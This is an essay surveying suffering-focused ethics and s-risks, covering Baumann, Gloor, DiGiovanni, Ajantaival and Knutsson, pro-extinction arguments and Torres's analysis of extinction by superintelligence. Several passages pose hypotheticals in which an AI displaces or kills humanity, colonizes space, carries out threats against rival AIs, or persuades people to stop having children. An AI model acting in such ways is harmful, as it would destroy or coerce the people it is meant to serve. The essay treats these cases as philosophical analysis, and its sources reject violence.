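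Powerful agents might also cause suffering on purpose. In war or extortion, one side could threaten to do whatever the other side most wants to prevent. If the other side cares about suffering, the threat may be to cause a great deal of it. Threats work only if the other side believes them, so an agent may carry one out to keep its credibility, even if it gains nothing else. Two AI systems that control large resources could get into the same kind of conflict even if neither is sadistic.

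Some people, though, are sadistic. Baumann and Althaus have studied leaders who score high on psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and ruled only part of the world, but a future dictator with advanced technology might rule all of it permanently. Baumann also thinks that some AI systems could develop similar personality traits.

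### What Baumann would do

Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, rules out trying to stop technological progress altogether because he expects that would cause a backlash. He recommends AI safety research focused on preventing the worst outcomes, particularly research on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid escalating conflicts. He also proposes giving an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it would not otherwise care about. For example, if an AI that wants to protect people is also built to hate the sight of a certain pattern, a blackmailer might threaten to display the pattern rather than to harm people. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the AI hates the pattern at least as much as it hates people being harmed.

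In politics, Baumann wants less polarization and fewer malevolent leaders. He mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible remedies for polarization. He also wants laws against extortion that still apply in radically different circumstances, and rules for space, where the lack of a coherent framework could lead to severe conflicts. Many of these proposals have supporters who have never heard of s-risks. That makes the proposals easier to advance, but an extra altruist may therefore add less than Baumann's claim of neglect suggests.

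Baumann thinks the values of future decision-makers are perhaps the most fundamental influence on the future. He therefore favors expanding the moral circle, which means getting people to take all sentient beings seriously, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer. He warns that careless advocacy could provoke a lasting backlash. Rozas finds this worry overdone, since scenarios in which a wider moral circle does harm seem much less plausible than those in which it does a lot of good. But the harmful scenarios include conflicts between altruists and their opponents, and Baumann argues that a few terrible outcomes can outweigh many good ones.

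Baumann's first choice may be to build capacity, so that people who want to reduce suffering will have more knowledge, allies and influence later. The field has room to grow. In a 2023 interview, Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he called himself "just a random guy on the internet" who had managed to write the first book on the topic.

### When AI causes the extinction

Human extinction would remove the people who might spread suffering into space, but whether it would remove the danger depends on what killed them. Lukas Gloor, who also writes on s-risks, examined this question in 2018 from the perspective of what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad things less likely.

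A pandemic or a nuclear war sets technology back, but an AI that destroyed or displaced humanity would survive with its technology intact. Like the paperclip maker in the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, it would probably colonize space, since more matter and energy help with almost any goal. It might also create sentient machines or simulations in the process. Gloor expects such a future to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering. Anyone who wants an empty universe therefore has reason to fear this kind of extinction.

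Gloor's argument has the opposite implication for other causes of extinction, because they might leave nothing from Earth to spread suffering. But he thinks civilization would usually recover from a pandemic or nuclear war, and he estimates a roughly 80 to 93 percent chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space colonization. He also estimates that preventing all of these catastrophes would make colonization 10 to 20 percent more likely, but only if one would otherwise happen. If the chance of one is 10 percent, preventing it makes colonization at most about 2 percent more likely.

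Prevention also has benefits from a downside-focused view, because it makes the world more stable and a civilization that had to rebuild might have worse values. Gloor tentatively judges that these benefits do not outweigh the added risk of colonization. He concludes that reducing extinction risks other than those from AI is unpromising for downside-focused views and may even be harmful. But he also says that people with such views should not increase the risk of extinction, and he accepts that reducing it can be part of a fair compromise with others.

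Gloor rates AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, more favorably. An AI with some compassion would accept a little inefficiency to avoid suffering, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. One danger is a near miss, such as an AI that is meant to create as many happy minds as possible but creates minds that aren't happy. An AI that shared human values could also face threats from rivals that an indifferent AI would not. Gloor therefore considers alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive when it ignores these dangers, and strongly positive when it takes care to avoid them.

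Later work has made this judgment more specific without reversing it. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An AI that does what its owner wants gives no protection if the owner is cruel, and stopping an AI from causing astronomical suffering may be easier than stopping it from taking power from humans. DiGiovanni prioritizes AI designs less prone to destructive conflict and near misses, as well as coordination and security at AI companies. A donor who mainly wants to prevent suffering therefore has less reason to fund alignment in general than Gloor's headline conclusion might suggest, and more reason to fund those parts of it. DiGiovanni also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes them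 a lower priority for people who expect the future to be very good.

### What Baumann says about extinction

*Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) lists four broad priorities that downside-focused altruists can share with those who most want humanity to survive. Longtermists can promote impartial concern for all present and future sentient beings. They can encourage compromise and help prevent great-power wars, which make both extinction and s-risks more likely. They can support foresight, including AI safety and governance, more caution about space colonization, and research into which causes matter most. They can also try to improve politics and keep a totalitarian regime from becoming permanent.

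The essay avoids the dispute over extinction by asking how to improve the long-term future "assuming civilisation does not go extinct". This is a fair way to find joint projects, and few longtermists would object to the list. But the assumption excludes preventing extinction, which many of the other longtermists care about most.

Nearly everything else the essay says about extinction is in two footnotes. In one, Baumann notes that work against nuclear war or pandemics may also make the world more stable, which is plausibly good from a suffering-focused perspective. Like Knutsson, he adds that if humanity went extinct, a worse alien civilization might take our place. In the other, he explains that he left extinction out because not all suffering-focused views give a reason to prevent it. He does not mean that such work is uncooperative, and he notes that a person can value humanity's survival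 and still put reducing suffering first.

The book has no chapter on extinction. According to Rozas, the subject comes up when Baumann distinguishes s-risks from existential risks. In the EA Forum session, Baumann said that the supposed implications of suffering-focused views about destroying the world "do not follow", and referred readers to a longer answer by Vinding.

He was blunter in the Sentientism interview when discussing antinatalism as a way to end all suffering. He called it the "most nuclear option of all", said it would cause an enormous backlash, and described it as "quite toxic and counterproductive" to the goal of preventing s-risks. He also declined to say that only suffering matters, and recommended humility and pluralism about values. These are reasons not to seek extinction, but they do not commit him to spending money on preventing it, and *Common ground for longtermists*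 does not recommend such spending.

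## Later defences and critics, 2021 to 2026

Baumann's reasons for not seeking extinction are practical, so they do not settle whether a suffering-focused theory would still rank an empty world above ours, or whether that ranking would count against the theory. Teo Ajantaival addressed both questions in a 2022 chapter, which he revised in 2024 for his book on minimalist views. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) lists the book among the year's highlights.

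Ajantaival made his task harder by assuming that only results matter, that nothing outside a being's experience can make its life go worse, and that an experience is equally bad whatever else happens in that life. Minimalists who reject these assumptions can more easily argue that killing people is wrong, because it violates their rights or harms them by frustrating their wish to live.

### An ideal world and a button

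On these assumptions, no world could be better than an empty one, because an empty world contains no trouble. But a populated world in which nobody was ever troubled would be equally good. Far more people share the ideal of untroubled lives than the ideal of emptiness, so Ajantaival thinks it misleading and needlessly divisive to present emptiness as the minimalist's only ideal. This corrects a common caricature, but the view still gives untroubled people little protection, because the fact that the two worlds are equally good is no reason to keep these people alive rather than end their lives painlessly.

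Ajantaival then imagines a button that would instantly end a world containing some suffering. He suspects that two biases make us recoil from pressing it. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things as they are, and omission bias is the tendency to judge harm we allow less harshly than equal harm we cause. To correct for them, he uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If Bob opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it, even if the change costs nothing, and would also oppose taking it away from patients who already have it, he may be showing status quo bias.

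To apply the test to the button, we ask whether we would create the world that we decline to end. A world left running and a newly created copy of it have the same future from the moment of choice. To exclude side effects, Ajantaival supposes that the inhabitants live in separate simulations and that whoever makes the choice lives outside their world.

As with Vinding's similar question, though, ending a world differs from declining to create one, because pressing the button would cut short people's plans and attachments. Ajantaival can ignore this difference because he counts only future experiences. Someone who thinks death harms its victim rejects that premise, and can treat the two choices differently without being biased.

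The hardest case for Ajantaival is a near-perfect paradise where any number of people lead blissful lives that they find meaningful, but one of them will have a single moment of mild suffering. Ajantaival accepts that it would be better, in theory, for this world to end before that moment. On a minimalist view, nobody's bliss can make up for anyone's suffering, so the paradise is slightly worse than nothing.

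He suggests two reasons why we resist this conclusion. Thinking about the end of such a world may distress us more than the brief moment would distress its victim, and we may fear that others will take us to be against life. Both reactions concern our own situation, which we are meant to ignore in the thought experiment. However, he gives no evidence that they explain our resistance, and a simpler explanation is that most people think the happy lives are worth something.

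### Bliss with a hellish end

Ajantaival's main defence is that rival theories have worse implications. He calls a theory "offsetting" if it holds that enough good can always make up for any amount of bad, as classical utilitarianism does. In "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation", one option is for everyone to live forever in complete peace, without suffering or anything that an offsetting view would count as positive pleasure. The other is a world of intense bliss that ends in hell.

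Suppose, for illustration, that the bliss amounts to 1,000 units and the hell to 900. The peaceful world scores 0 and the other scores 100, so a classical utilitarian must choose the world that ends in hell. Someone who gave suffering ten times the weight of happiness would reject that world at these figures, but would have to choose it if the bliss exceeded 9,000 units.

The example assumes that lasting peace is worth nothing. But many classical utilitarians would call contentment mildly pleasant, and an eternity of mild pleasure would outweigh any finite amount of bliss. Another of Ajantaival's cases avoids this problem. In it, a vast population is already almost as happy as possible, and the only way to make it slightly happier is to create a smaller population whose lives are hell. If the happy population is large enough, classical utilitarianism recommends creating the smaller population.

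These comparisons leave out views in between, such as Ord's threshold version of negative utilitarianism. If the suffering in Ajantaival's example of hell is too severe for any amount of happiness to outweigh, the threshold view gives the answer most people would probably want in both cases.

| Choice | Classical utilitarianism | Minimalist view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-perfect paradise or an empty world | Paradise | Empty world | Paradise |
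| Lasting peace or bliss that ends in hell | Bliss, then hell | Lasting peace | Lasting peace |

Anthony DiGiovanni acknowledges that threshold views seem to imply that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a minute chance of one extremely bad experience, though he adds that tiny probabilities cause trouble for other theories too. Even so, someone who holds a threshold view can deny that bliss outweighs extreme suffering without having to favour ending a paradise to prevent a moment's discomfort.

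Ajantaival also gives an example that counts against every theory on which only experiences matter. The example is a world full of knowledge, accomplishments and relationships, whose people feel neither pleasure nor pain. All such theories imply that it would be better to end these lives painlessly than to add the slightest pain. He grants that one could take this as a reason to reject all of them, including his own.

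### Acting in the real world

Ajantaival rejects trying to empty the real world. He argues that people who fixate on a perfect end state come to think that reaching it justifies any risk. In his view, a consequentialist should count all of an act's effects, including what happens if it fails. For example, even if the whole world ought to close its factory farms, a small group that tried to close them by force would probably fail and turn more powerful groups against its cause.

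He also argues that a civilization with both the will and the technology to end all suffering on Earth by ending life there would have a reason not to do so. The same compassion and power would enable it to prevent far greater suffering elsewhere in the universe, but only if it survived. This argument is strongest if there is suffering elsewhere to prevent and the civilization would stay compassionate as it spread, and both are very uncertain.

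Ajantaival recommends treating nonviolence as practically absolute in everyday conduct. He compares this with ahimsa, the Jain and Buddhist principle of not hurting any sentient being. Like Mayerfeld, he fears that people will make exceptions in their own favor, so he wants them to make the principle part of their character. He adds that eroding such norms is a major risk factor for s-risks. He justifies this policy by its results, as Vinding does his rule against trying to destroy the world. The policy protects even people whose lives contain more suffering than they prevent.

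In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) are more willing to give up strict negative utilitarianism. They explain that someone can deny that anything is good in itself and still hold that destruction is wrong, or that it is bad for those it destroys. They argue that the objection, if it succeeds, refutes only strict negative utilitarianism and does not show that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. In a note, they express sympathy for rejecting any moral theory that prescribes immoral behavior.

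That is a cleaner answer than Ajantaival's, but it requires a suitable ban on killing. One of their examples of a suffering-focused view is a principle that Ohlsson proposed in 1979. It holds that benefits to people whose lives would be acceptable anyway can never outweigh the wrong of killing someone or causing unbearable suffering. This would forbid replacing humanity with happier beings, and also accepting a hellish end in exchange for bliss. As worded, though, it does not cover killing people to spare others unbearable suffering, which is what a negative utilitarian world-exploder would claim to be doing.

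### When the verdict still stands

Some readers of Ajantaival's chapter thought his practical advice did not address the real problem. One pointed out that the theoretical result is trivial to prove. If a view ranks worlds only by how much bad they contain, and an empty world contains none, then nothing can be better than making the world empty forever. Ajantaival accepted the reasoning but replied that the worries behind the question are too complex for a yes-or-no answer.

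Other readers asked about individual victims. One asked whether the view implies that the Nazis did the children they shot a favor, even if shooting them was wrong. Another imagined someone who declines to save a drowning child because a normal life would bring the child more suffering than drowning.

Vinding replied that a minimalist can at most call such a death less bad than the alternative, and would insist on rescuing the child because the child may go on to help others and everyone benefits from strong norms of protecting life. He added that on some suffering-focused views, a life's badness depends on how its parts fit together, so pain endured for a goal is worse if death prevents the person from reaching it. He also gave a counterexample to classical utilitarianism, which would leave someone in extreme agony and desperate for it to stop if enough bliss were to follow.

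The counterexample is powerful, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the drowning child. On the view Ajantaival defends, we should rescue the child because of the effects on other people and to relieve the child's present distress, but most of us think we should do it mainly so that the child can live.

### The case for extinction

Pro-extinctionists think CRS is too cautious. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an EA Forum post, collects pro-extinction arguments without endorsing them. One is that humanity ought to die out now to avoid s-risks, because it could create astronomical suffering, especially with more advanced AI. Readers replied that conflict and unsafe AI raise the risk of both extinction and s-risks, and that humanity might one day relieve suffering in other parts of the universe. The post's author liked this last idea but wondered whether humans would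 ever be kind or advanced enough to do it.

According to BioEdge (2025), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp has mused that immediate extinction would at least end the collective pain of existence.

The Pro Extinction Movement, which began in 2024, wants the widest possible extinction. Its statement, *Extinctionism*, rejects violence and self-harm. It calls for a strong, healthy humanity that would abolish suffering first for animals, then for any life in space and finally for humans. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a 19th-century precursor, the German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann, who wanted civilization to keep advancing until it discovered how to end all life in the universe.

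Ajantaival's point about what a compassionate civilization could do elsewhere does not refute this plan, because the movement wants humans to survive until they have carried it out. His warning about perfect end states applies better. A plan to end all life would make enemies of nearly everyone, and conflict is one of the most likely sources of s-risks. Humans able to reach every inhabited planet could also spread suffering there if their values changed.

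A simpler obstacle to voluntary extinction on Earth is that if some people refuse to have children, the next generation will come from those who want them. According to slides on HedWeb, the website of David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, "hard" antinatalism won't work "because of selection pressure".

In 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that the FBI officially called the attack terrorism driven by "antinatalist beliefs", and adds that most antinatalists reject violence. Vinding had warned that attempts to end life would discredit concern for suffering. The FBI's description is consistent with that warning, but one attack is little evidence about public opinion.

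### Whether to pay for humanity's survival

A person can oppose all this and still doubt that preventing extinction does any good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had argued in an essay that our descendants would probably share our considered values, and that even people focused on suffering should consider who might colonize space in our place. DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the expected value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive.

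DiGiovanni worked out what that last argument requires. Let *p* be the probability that nonhumans colonize space if humans die out, and let *x* be how many times worse their colonization would be than ours. The expected suffering after extinction is then *p* × *x* times the suffering from human colonization, so extinction is worse only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is one in four, for example, nonhuman colonization would have to be more than four times as bad as ours. This calculation favours the case for survival, because it ignores the fact that later colonizers would reach less of the universe.

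DiGiovanni considers the possibility that humans might improve wild animals' lives one of the best suffering-focused reasons to keep humans around. But a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths would add one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation. That would cancel the benefit even if humans ended all such suffering on Earth, and DiGiovanni considers the figures conservative.

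Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimated how much suffering humans might relieve in space. They assumed that our descendants would put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into opposed ones. DiGiovanni thinks we can justify a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which is low enough to reverse their result. Such estimates depend too heavily on their assumptions to show that survival would be bad, but they support DiGiovanni's more modest claim that it is not robustly good.

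DiGiovanni argues that moral uncertainty does not settle the matter either. Happy future lives might have great value, but a larger future could also contain ever more suffering, so the stakes are just as unlimited on a view that gives priority to suffering.

Even so, DiGiovanni does not favor raising the risk of extinction. Doing so could provoke the backlash that Vinding feared and make other global catastrophes more likely. DiGiovanni instead recommends working on s-risks and improving the future, which is close to the position of Ajantaival and Baumann.

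But there is a middle course between funding survival and causing extinction. In the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on extinction and the value of the future, one participant called the far future bad on average. Asked why anyone with that view shouldn't try to increase extinction risk, they replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. The questioner responded that persuading people to stop preventing extinction would break neither rule.

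Knutsson (2021) explores this middle course by listing non-violent activities that could form part of a path to human extinction. He guesses that extinction is less bad than the other realistic outcomes, as long as enhanced or artificial beings don't directly replace us. His main doubts are factual, such as whether wild animals would suffer more without humans. He thinks public resources should go to reducing extreme suffering and violence, not to preventing extinction. He makes an exception for projects that also prevent suffering, for example by averting an extinction that would involve a great deal of it.

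Knutsson ranks influencing policy as the most effective activity on his list. He argues that describing peaceful options makes violence less likely, and notes that the works he recommends by Vinding and Baumann do not advocate extinction. His proposal is in some tension with their emphasis on cooperation. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* advised against obstructing people who build survival shelters, and a campaign to cut off their public funding comes close to obstruction.

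### Extinction by superintelligence

Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the state of having died out, which offers a way to sort these positions. Torres then applies the distinction to extinction caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

| Position | Dying out | Having died out |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short | Neither good nor bad in itself |
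| Further-loss view | Bad for the same reasons | Also bad, because of what the future would have contained |
| Pro-extinctionist view | Usually bad for the same reasons | Better than continuing to exist |

Suppose the AI persuaded everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappeared over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would have no objection, and a pro-extinctionist would approve. A further-loss theorist would see a tragedy, because there would be no more happiness, art or science. If the AI killed everyone instead, nearly all of them would condemn the killing, but pro-extinctionists would add that things improved once the last person was dead.

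Torres counts Knutsson among the pro-extinctionists because he calls an empty world the best possible one, though he does not call it good. The paper does not discuss CRS, which is harder to classify. Ajantaival's theory ranks the absence of all sentient life above any world with suffering in it, and in that sense it is pro-extinctionist. But Torres's categories are about humans, and neither Ajantaival nor Vinding claims that the world would be better without us. If a surviving humanity would prevent suffering elsewhere, they could regard the absence of humans as a further loss. They would also need to know what the AI did next, since it might fill space with suffering.

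Torres points out that some philosophers would not count every such catastrophe as human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that replaced us. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that many people in AI development lean toward maximizing total well-being, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. This scenario resembles Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth, in which classical utilitarianism requires replacing everyone with happier machines. AI companies are already trying to build more powerful systems, unlike the weapon Smart imagined for his ruler.
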